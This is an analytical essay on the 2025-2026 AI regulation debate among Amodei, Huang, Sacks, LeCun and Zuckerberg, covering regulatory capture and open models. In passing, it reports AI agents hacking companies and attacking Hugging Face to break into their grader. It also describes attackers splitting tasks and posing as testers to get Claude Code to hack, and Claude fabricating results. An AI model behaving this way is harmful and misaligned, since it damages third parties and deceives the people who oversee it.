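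Amodei himself responded on 30 July, on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. He said the charge was that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry, and called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei was also angry at being called a doomer who wanted to slow things down. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within a few years, and Amodei said this had taught him how urgent scientific progress was. Nvidia replied that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic.

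### Whether each man described the other fairly

Huang's paraphrase misstates what Amodei has said. In his proposals before and after VivaTech, Amodei assumes that several companies will build frontier AI. In his January 2026 essay, he asked for transparency rules for "every frontier AI company" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June 2026 he proposed safety tests that would apply to Anthropic's models along with everyone else's, and in September he asked the leading developers to set standards together.

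Huang also exaggerated the jobs forecast. Amodei had spoken of losing half of entry-level office jobs, but Huang described the forecast as covering everyone's job. A year later, in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang called the idea that AI would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense." That idea still goes much further than Amodei's forecast, though Huang did not name him this time.

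The charge has some basis, however. Amodei doubts that every competitor is fit to build the technology. He told Kantrowitz that safety work fails at a company whose leaders are insincere, and gave this as a reason for leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic. He also wants to deny Chinese developers the chips they need to reach the frontier. Huang could fairly have said that Amodei wants fewer companies at the frontier than Huang does. He could also have argued, as other critics do, that Amodei's proposals would favour Anthropic whatever their purpose.

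Amodei restated Huang's accusation fairly accurately. Huang had said that Amodei thought Anthropic should be the only company building AI, which is nearly the same as saying that Amodei wanted to control the industry. Calling the accusation a lie is harder to justify, because that implies Huang knew it was false. He may just as well have been making a hostile guess about a rival's motives.

### Huang's answer to the nuclear comparison

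Amodei brought the argument back to chips with his nuclear comparison in January 2026. Nvidia had already announced plans to invest in Anthropic, so Huang had reason to be polite. In March, when someone asked him how Anthropic could have handled its contract dispute with the Pentagon better, he praised the wish to warn people about AI but added that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026)).

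Huang was blunter in April. When Patel paraphrased Amodei's line about Boeing and North Korea, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then offered enriched uranium as a comparison, since it has both peaceful and military uses, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". He argued that China can make AI chips itself, and that the same logic would justify banning the sale of ordinary processors, memory chips or even electricity. Patel replied that the United States does restrict equipment for making the most advanced memory. Huang said that American companies sell plenty of ordinary memory and processors to China, and that they should.

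The second reason is the better one. Almost any useful technology strengthens the country that buys it, so supporters of controls have to explain why AI chips in particular should be restricted. Amodei's explanation is that he expects powerful AI within a few years, and someone who rejects that forecast has little reason to accept the comparison.

Amodei's boastful missile seller is a caricature of Huang, who does say that national security comes first, but it reflects a real gap in his argument. Patel asked him directly whether, benefits aside, extra compute for China had a potential downside. Huang answered by describing the harm of giving up the Chinese market. Earlier he had said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He agreed that it would be "not good" if a Chinese company reached Mythos's abilities first, but did not say how much selling chips would raise the chance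 of that.

Patel also raised Amodei's argument that the next few years matter most. Huang replied that if those years were critical, then that was when the world's models had to be built on American technology. That would protect Nvidia's position among developers, but he conceded that it would not guarantee against China using such a model for an attack.

### "We don't need any new laws"

Huang's opposition to regulation hardened during 2026. In a June interview in the Daily Herald, he said some government regulation and safety standards were needed. He compared AI to the car, which people portrayed as a killer of children until society adapted by building pavements and crossings and keeping children out of the road. The comparison supports a moderate position better than the one he took later, because governments built most of the crossings and wrote the traffic laws.

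By July, Huang had told Axios that "science fiction" fears might lead Washington to overreact. In early September, he urged governments at a G20 meeting not to regulate theoretical harms, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reports that in a public phone call on 14 September, he agreed with Trump that the warnings of AI doom were a hoax and told him "you saw through all of that".

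The next day Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Huang and Amodei in turn on the same stage at Dreamforce, the company's conference in San Francisco. Amodei had published his plan for pacing three days earlier.

Amodei went first. He asked the audience to imagine that a rival carmaker had a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes. A company that believed it had the best safety record should still examine its own cars before blaming the rival. He then went through the three steps of his plan. According to a Chinese account, 金融界's *AI巨头吵翻了！黄仁勋：AI不需要新法律* (2026), he also said that companies and society had captured only 5 to 10% of the value of existing AI. This partly addresses Huang's worry about adoption. If most of the value of today's models is still unused, businesses could keep adopting AI for years while frontier development slowed.

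Later in the same keynote, Huang said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety an engineering problem that developers could manage by building good test environments and checking their products thoroughly. A company unsure of a product could hold it back until it was confident. He saw speed and safety as compatible, and argued that a law forcing a choice between them would solve a problem that did not exist. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, reports that he advised companies to "run as fast as you can", but to "take a pause" if they felt a system was not under control. Three days later he told CBS News that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can".

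Huang trusts companies to do this because "the market forces are already there". A business that sells an unreliable product loses customers and may face lawsuits under existing law. Regulation also has drawbacks, especially when legislators write rules for dangers that nobody has yet seen, as Amodei himself had acknowledged in January.

Huang also thinks fear itself does damage. His favourite example is radiology, where a prominent AI scientist predicted years ago that AI would soon replace radiologists and advised people not to enter the profession. Huang says AI has since spread through the field, yet the number of radiologists has grown, because reading scans is only one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease. The example is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about jobs, but it is much less relevant to whether someone could use a model to make a biological weapon.

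Huang and Amodei agree that a company should slow down when it loses control of a system. Huang would let each company decide when that has happened, while Amodei wants outsiders to check and competitors to accept the same limits. Market forces support Huang's position better when a defect harms the customer, as failed brakes harm a driver, than when it harms strangers. OpenAI's agents harmed another company when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack happened during an evaluation, so holding back a product until it passed its tests would not have prevented it.

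## The accusation that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

Huang argues mainly that new AI laws are unnecessary. David Sacks makes the more serious accusation that Anthropic frightens people to get laws that will protect it from competitors. The best-known exchange over this accusation began in October 2025 with a speech by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work.

### Clark's speech and Sacks's reply

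Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But when people turn the light on AI, he said, they find "true creatures" that nobody fully understands. He called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems pursue goals their makers never meant to give them. In 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling through the same high-score target, setting the boat on fire each time and never finishing the race. Clark thought current language models had the same problem. He also worried that AI had begun to write parts of the systems that would replace it.

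Clark's requests were mild, and he did not ask for licences. He wanted AI companies to listen to unions, religious leaders and others, and he invited the public to force companies to publish what they knew about jobs, children's safety and misbehaving models. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that the best hope was to tell far more people what AI companies worried about. A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to frighten the public and then legislate. Clark concluded that some crisis would come anyway, and that disclosure rules should exist before it did.

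Sacks quoted the essay on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also thought early, modest rules would help AI avoid the restrictive reaction the nuclear industry had met. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back California's transparency law, SB 53. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

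A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that damaging start-ups "makes no sense for us" because Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of them.

Sacks's claim about state laws was the weakest part of his post. Anthropic had backed one California bill, and the Senate had rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, so support for letting states regulate AI extended far beyond Anthropic.

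### The charge in 2026

The charge became more plausible in June 2026, when Anthropic went beyond supporting a duty to publish safety plans and asked for the government to be able to block releases. Publishing safety plans does little to keep a rival out of the market, but a government that can block releases might keep one out altogether. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how Sacks used Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, to argue that approval rules would give Chinese developers an opening because China would not adopt them.

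In July Sacks objected to labelling Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he argued that American companies, including the coding start-up Cursor, had built products on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He said the label would cripple American open-source AI and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition."

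Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thought Anthropic's leaders wanted control more than profit. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, he argued that they believe only they should develop leading AI and expect AI to be able to do all economic work. He concluded that they effectively want "power over everything and everyone". His conclusion depends on the claim that they believe only they should develop leading AI. Huang had also attributed this belief to Amodei, but Amodei's proposals contradict it.

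In August the investor Gavin Baker offered secondhand evidence for the accusation. On the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, he said that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly denied it himself. Baker thanked an Anthropic researcher for correcting him, but fell back on the much weaker claim that serious people in Silicon Valley believed some version of the story because it fitted Amodei's public message.

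Amodei answered Baker on X on 15 August. He rejected the idea that a country must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely, calling this a "false choice". Courts can seem elitist, he wrote, but they protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, and fair institutions could restrain AI companies in a similar way. He said Anthropic tried to write proposals that would slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. It preferred tests that were stricter for the most capable models, and a form of pacing that would hold back the best models without constraining developers who were catching up.

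He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the scaling laws, which favour whoever has the most compute. He thought open weights help only somewhat, because the companies with the most chips still have an advantage in using those weights.

Amodei wrote that pacing of this kind "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". Four weeks later, in his September plan, he said that developers would lose no commercial advantage from it. He may have meant that the leading companies would keep their relative positions while smaller ones gained on all of them. Even so, the two descriptions would appeal to different audiences, and a company could cite either depending on how legislators wrote the rule.

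Baker had also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei replied that people had distrusted companies and governments for decades, and that actually curing cancer would do more to win them over than advertising (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that models would sit in long queues for approval while China carried on. He said Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize."

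Sacks and Amodei were closer on who should regulate AI than this suggests. StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, a summary of the podcast, quotes Sacks as saying that a self-regulatory organisation would be "infinitely better than creating a new government agency", provided that it dealt only with catastrophic risk. In his August post, Amodei supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation that is funded by American brokers and writes and enforces rules for them under government supervision. Such a body might move faster than an agency, but it would give the largest AI companies an easier way to shape their own rules, so Sacks's preference for one is odd given his opposition to regulatory capture.

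By September, Sacks had extended the charge to competition law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told both companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause.

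His worry about a cartel is reasonable. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may lose, just as they can when competitors agree to produce less. Liability has the advantage that a small developer pays nothing until its product hurts someone, and a large company has no approval agency to influence. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and a start-up whose AI agents caused harm on the scale Amodei fears would go bankrupt.

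### Why a company might want regulation

The idea behind the charge comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Government cash subsidies attract new companies that want a share, so existing companies often gain more from rules that keep newcomers out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

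Consumers pay for such rules but rarely stop them. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler followed the economist Mancur Olson in thinking that a small group of producers organises more easily than a large number of consumers.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He also acknowledged that some regulations, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the regulated industry.

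Stigler's theory does not explain why voters might welcome rules that cost them money. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He noted that companies often want the protection regulation can give them, as London's weavers did when they got a rule about cloth into Magna Carta. His title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave them a respectable public case. Bootleggers, who profited because the legal shops were closed, were "simply in it for the money" (Yandle, quoted in Rick Sincere Thoughts, 2016).

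Under Sacks's accusation, Anthropic is both the Baptist and the bootlegger, since it gives the warnings and would also profit. But the Baptists in Yandle's story are sincere. A bootlegger's profit does not show that the Baptists' concern is false, or that closing liquor shops fails to reduce drunkenness.

Unlike the industries in Stigler's usual case, most of the AI industry has resisted binding rules. The accusation against Anthropic therefore needs an explanation of how one company could use regulation against others in its own industry. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave one in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, also from 1983. A company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals more and so lets the company raise its prices. It may be enough that the rivals charge more or sell less, even if they stay in business.

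### A fixed cost for a large and a small company

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing and legal work. A large company sells a billion units of service a year at $1 each, and a small one sells 50 million at the same price. Both spend 80 cents to provide each unit. The law adds 1 cent per unit to the large company's costs and 20 cents per unit to the small company's, which eliminates the small company's profit.

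| Situation | Large company's yearly profit | Small company's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | $200 million | $10 million |
| The law covers both, and the price stays at $1 | $190 million | $0 |
| The small company leaves, and the price rises to $1.05 | $240 million | None |
| The law exempts the small company | $190 million | $10 million |

The large company gains only if the price rises, and it would struggle to charge 5 cents more without losing customers if other large companies wanted them too. Anthropic competes with Google and OpenAI, which can also afford to comply, so it might not be able to raise prices at all even if a small rival left the market.

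If small companies are exempt, the law only costs the large company money, but it can put companies in between at a disadvantage. A company that had just outgrown the exemption, with $500 million in sales and the same margins, would make $100 million in profit before compliance costs and spend a tenth of it on complying, while the large company would spend a twentieth of its profit. Medium-sized companies are also the most likely to become serious rivals. Unlike these compliance costs, the penalties in Anthropic's June proposal were tied to global revenue, so the largest companies could pay the most.

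Fixed costs have had this effect in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small ones, and many smaller American banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

### What evidence of capture would look like

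If Anthropic were seeking regulatory capture, its proposals should show signs of it. One sign would be a rule that favored companies already in the market, such as one that let existing models keep their approval while new ones had to wait for tests. A standard that only Anthropic's procedures met would also be suspicious, though less so, because a company that believed in a safety practice would probably adopt it before asking others to.

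An exemption for small companies is only weak evidence against the accusation, because legislators might have protected AI start-ups whatever Anthropic wanted. Stigler found that small companies tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. Under one American scheme for rationing oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. The exemption is stronger evidence if Anthropic proposed it, as Amodei says it did for SB 53.

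Another sign of regulatory capture would be a burden on rivals that the law's stated purpose did not explain. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more. The number of stations a truck served made no difference to the damage it did to roads, but trucks that ran between stations competed with trains.

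Open-weight models are the hardest case to judge by this test. Stigler observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine but encourage bread. Start-ups that build products on Claude are like bread to Anthropic, and Amodei is right that he has no reason to harm them. Free models that customers could use instead of Claude are more like margarine. Rules that were stricter for open models would help Anthropic, but there is also a safety reason for them, because a developer cannot recall an open model after finding a fault in it. A restriction that applied even to open models too weak to be dangerous would be stronger evidence of capture.

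Private lobbying could also reveal a company's aims if the company asked officials for tougher rules on its rivals than it supported in public. Some safety advocates instead accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill strong safety rules in California, New York and the European Union while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight, an allegation described in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If this is true, Anthropic misled the public, but it was trying to reduce its own regulatory burden. Weak rules could still serve the company by heading off stricter ones, but they would do little to drive start-ups out of business, which is what Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting.

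### Benefit, intention and bad rules

The charge of regulatory capture often combines three claims: that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it supports, that it supports them for that reason, and that the rules are bad. Any of these could be true without the others.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by regulatory adviser Eric Miller, mostly argues that Anthropic would benefit. Miller writes that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not manage complicated compliance rules. He compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for cheaper generics. But Amodei's June proposal covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and few ten-person companies train models that large. Miller's argument applies better to well-funded challengers and large open-weight developers.

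A financial motive alone does not prove Sacks's claim about intention. Clark and Amodei wrote their article about the racing boat in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, which is evidence that they did not invent their fears to protect the company. The article does not explain why they prefer one kind of law to another today. They may sincerely fear the technology and still favour the remedy that suits their business.

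Whether the rules are bad depends on what they would do. A testing agency that created long queues would do so no matter who had proposed it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from Stigler's work that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Chains can probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses can, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison does not fully answer Sacks, because restaurants don't have to wait for officials to test each new dish. An AI developer that releases a model every few weeks could lose a lot from a test that takes months, but much less from one that takes days.

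Motives still matter when a company helps to write the rules. Legislators depend on AI companies for technical advice about which models to test and what counts as failure, and a company could use that role to favour itself in ways outsiders would miss. People can accept that this danger exists and still support regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

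### The accusers' interests

Sacks is a venture capitalist (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), and Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded, invests in software start-ups. Many such companies do better when they can build on cheap or free models and release products without waiting for approval. Baker is also an investor. Fortune quotes LeCun telling a senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

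These interests do not prove that the accusers are insincere, any more than Anthropic's revenue proves that Amodei is. But Sacks's position was more troubling than an ordinary investor's because he was also advising the president on the rules start-ups would have to follow. He gave up his post as White House AI adviser in March 2026, but Constantin notes that he was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in September.

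## Meta's case against warnings of catastrophe

Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg both reject Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe, but for different reasons. LeCun thinks language models will never be intelligent enough to justify the warnings, and that the companies issuing them want to regulate open models out of existence. Zuckerberg expects AI to exceed human abilities within a few years, and thinks the danger is that a few companies or governments will control it. If LeCun is right about language models, Meta has spent billions of dollars on the wrong technology. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, partly because he thought the company cared too much about catching up with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

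### What LeCun thinks language models cannot do

In June 2026 LeCun spoke at VivaTech, the Paris trade show where Huang had criticised Amodei a year earlier. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he called people who expect ever larger language models to become superintelligent "LLM pilled". He granted that the models were useful, and even superhuman at translation and some programming, but said they would not lead to human-level intelligence. He argued that the labs all poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none dares to try anything else.

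LeCun's alternative is a "world model". It takes in images, sound and sensor readings as well as text, and predicts what would happen if a machine took a particular action, so that software can plan ahead. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised €1 billion to build such models, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

He also denies that a more intelligent machine would want power. In 2023, he said that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful (Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*).

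At VivaTech, LeCun described language models as a way to spread knowledge rather than create it. This claim was already hard to defend two months later. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* notes that by August an unreleased Anthropic model had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, after an employee with no formal mathematical training asked it to.

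Many of the warnings also don't depend on AI having human-level intelligence or a wish to dominate. The program that set its racing boat on fire in 2016 was very simple and did so while pursuing a score. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were trying to break into the system that graded them. LeCun's argument is strongest against Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which LeCun said would not arrive in the next year. It is much weaker against the fear that people will misuse today's models, or that agents will do damage while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

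### The accusation of 2023

In 2023, two years before Sacks made a similar accusation, LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He thought control of AI by a few companies was a far more serious danger than a machine running amok, and that developers could keep AI safe by building in objectives and guardrails.

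He also wanted open models for a reason that does not depend on how dangerous AI is. He expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture, and thought people everywhere should be able to contribute to them. At VivaTech he added that people will get most of their information through AI assistants, and that every assistant, like every newspaper, has biases. He is therefore promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for many groups to train an open model together and build their own assistants on it. A country that depended on two or three American companies for its assistants would have good reason to worry about their biases even if Amodei were right about the risks.

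### The row over an AI-run cyberattack

The accusation returned in November 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

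The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking into it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

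Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reports. He accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

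Some security experts also doubted Anthropic's report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", and that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the traces an attack leaves behind, such as the addresses of the computers it came from. Other organisations use these traces to check whether the same group has attacked them. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users could not get such results (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*).

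Beaumont's complaint is the most damaging, because without such traces nobody outside could confirm how much of the work Claude had done. The false identities and the divided tasks at least partly answer Tentler's question. The 80 to 90% figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it measures Claude's share of the labour, and people still made the important decisions. By August 2026, AI models had hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and one of the models was Meta's, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Those incidents make it much harder to dismiss AI-run attacks as marketing, although they do not confirm Anthropic's figures for 2025.

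LeCun's claim about motive went beyond anything in the report. Anthropic recommended better detection, shared information about threats and stronger safeguards, and did not ask for a new law or limits on open models. The group had used Anthropic's own closed model to do the hacking. But Anthropic could notice the attack and ban the accounts only because Claude ran on computers the company controlled. If the group had downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, no developer would have been watching. Supporters of open models need an answer to this lack of monitoring, even if Anthropic was also advertising.

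### LeCun after Meta

LeCun's 2026 statements are his own, not Meta's. At VivaTech he said companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal." That is an exaggeration. ANI's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams AI Rivals Over Controlled Development* (2026) reports that in July Amodei listed safety testing of all sufficiently capable models among Anthropic's aims, which would apply to open and closed models alike. But anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. If testers took that into account, the most capable open models might never pass, which for their developers would be much like a ban.

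LeCun compared people who would block the technology to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, and called such resistance "medieval obscurantist". He also dismissed security fears, saying that engineers had dealt with the spam and scams that email brought. The printing comparison is a fair warning about the harm censorship can do, but an AI agent, unlike a book, can act on information, for example by searching a network for a flaw and exploiting it.

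LeCun also applied this principle to Anthropic, a company he dislikes. When the US government barred foreigners from the company's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June, he condemned the move and again compared it to banning the printing press.

In May LeCun told Axios that warnings of mass job losses and human extinction were "extremely destructive" and were making some high-school students depressed. He advised people "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have an interest in making their products seem powerful (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). LeCun himself has an interest in making language models seem weak, because his investors have bet €1 billion that such models will fall short.

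### Zuckerberg on who controls superintelligence

Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to arrive soon and wants everyone to have it. In a July 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, he complained that other labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and said that developing AI under tight control would mean "abandoning our values". He also called it "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once, because people want different things.

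Zuckerberg gave the full argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. He thinks people with competing interests and equally good AI would check one another, and would together check companies and governments. He therefore wants an agent to pursue its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than its developer's values.

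Zuckerberg is right that no AI could satisfy everyone, but this is an argument against putting a single AI in charge of the world, which Amodei has not proposed. People who disagree about taxes and religion nearly all agree that an AI should not help anyone start a pandemic. A developer can train an AI to refuse such help, and test whether it does, without deciding whose values are best.

Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Amodei shares it, but relies on fair institutions to restrain whoever has the technology. Zuckerberg can reply that institutions are easier to corrupt when only a few people have the most powerful tools.

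Much depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Lawyers in court can answer each other before a judge decides, but a person who releases a virus needs to succeed only once, and the victims' AI cannot stop a virus with arguments. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course if harmful examples began to appear.

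A Platformer column, whose author discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would deal with an irreversible harm such as an engineered pandemic. The plan to change course is especially weak for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them. Controls on dangerous materials would still help, so the danger depends partly on how well governments enforce those controls.

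Zuckerberg's case is stronger on cybersecurity. He points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair its systems after the July attack. Restricting good models to a few approved users would leave many small organisations without that help. But a hospital may take months to install a fix, and a criminal with the same model could exploit the flaw on the first day. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need a head start, and proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so engineers can fix weaknesses in those systems before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given their most capable hacking models to selected defenders first. He differs from them mainly over how long everyone else should wait, and he would not let the government's review significantly delay a release.

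### When AI improves itself

Zuckerberg acknowledges that recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for his theory. He writes that a lab would fall behind if it refused to let its AI spend much of its compute on improving itself. But an AI that succeeded might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity and become more powerful than everyone else combined.

He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the great majority of it to people's own goals. But his own figure implies that the smaller share could still be more powerful. If a company gave 90% of its compute to users and 10% to a self-improving AI that used it 100 times as efficiently, the AI would have about eleven times the effective computing power of all the users together. Sharing the efficiency gain with users would restore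 the balance, but the company or the AI would have to choose to share it.

Competition also undermines the commitment, because if a rival spent more on self-improvement, every other lab would have to follow or fall behind. Amodei describes the same problem and concludes that companies need a common limit and outside inspectors. Zuckerberg asks labs to watch their systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour.

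He also finds it strange that people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs are rushing to build it. Amodei answers that others would build it anyway, and Zuckerberg reasons the same way about AI self-improvement.

### Customers, lawsuits and everyone else

On 15 September, three days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, Zuckerberg (2026) replied on X without naming him. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. People will not want agents that ignore their wishes, he argued, and companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind.

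Zuckerberg's main example was Muse, Meta's AI agent, which Meta had held back for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he wrote. He added that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and had committed most of its compute to serving people, and that other labs could do the same. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that this put him closer to Huang than to Amodei.

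The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a law. It also fits poorly with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg warned that a policy delaying American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He acknowledged in it that more time might sometimes lead to safer solutions, so he can consistently say that a company should choose when to wait. But Meta's delay lasted several months and did it no obvious harm, which suggests that a short government review would not be disastrous either.

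Huang had also relied on the market, and the same objection applies: customers have little reason to punish an agent that serves them well but harms a stranger. When Meta's model hacked another company, the victim was not the model's user.

Lawsuits are supposed to fill this gap, but they only partly do. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so even under a perfect court system its expected loss would be only $1 billion. Victims would also have to prove which model did the damage and that its developer was to blame, which would be especially hard if someone else had modified an open-weight model and was running it in secret.

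Zuckerberg's essay offers one internal check. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety standards for new models and review whether each release meets them. He urged other labs to do the same. This is better than leaving the decision to one executive, but Meta is, in his words, "a founder-controlled company", so the directors would be restraining the man who controls it.

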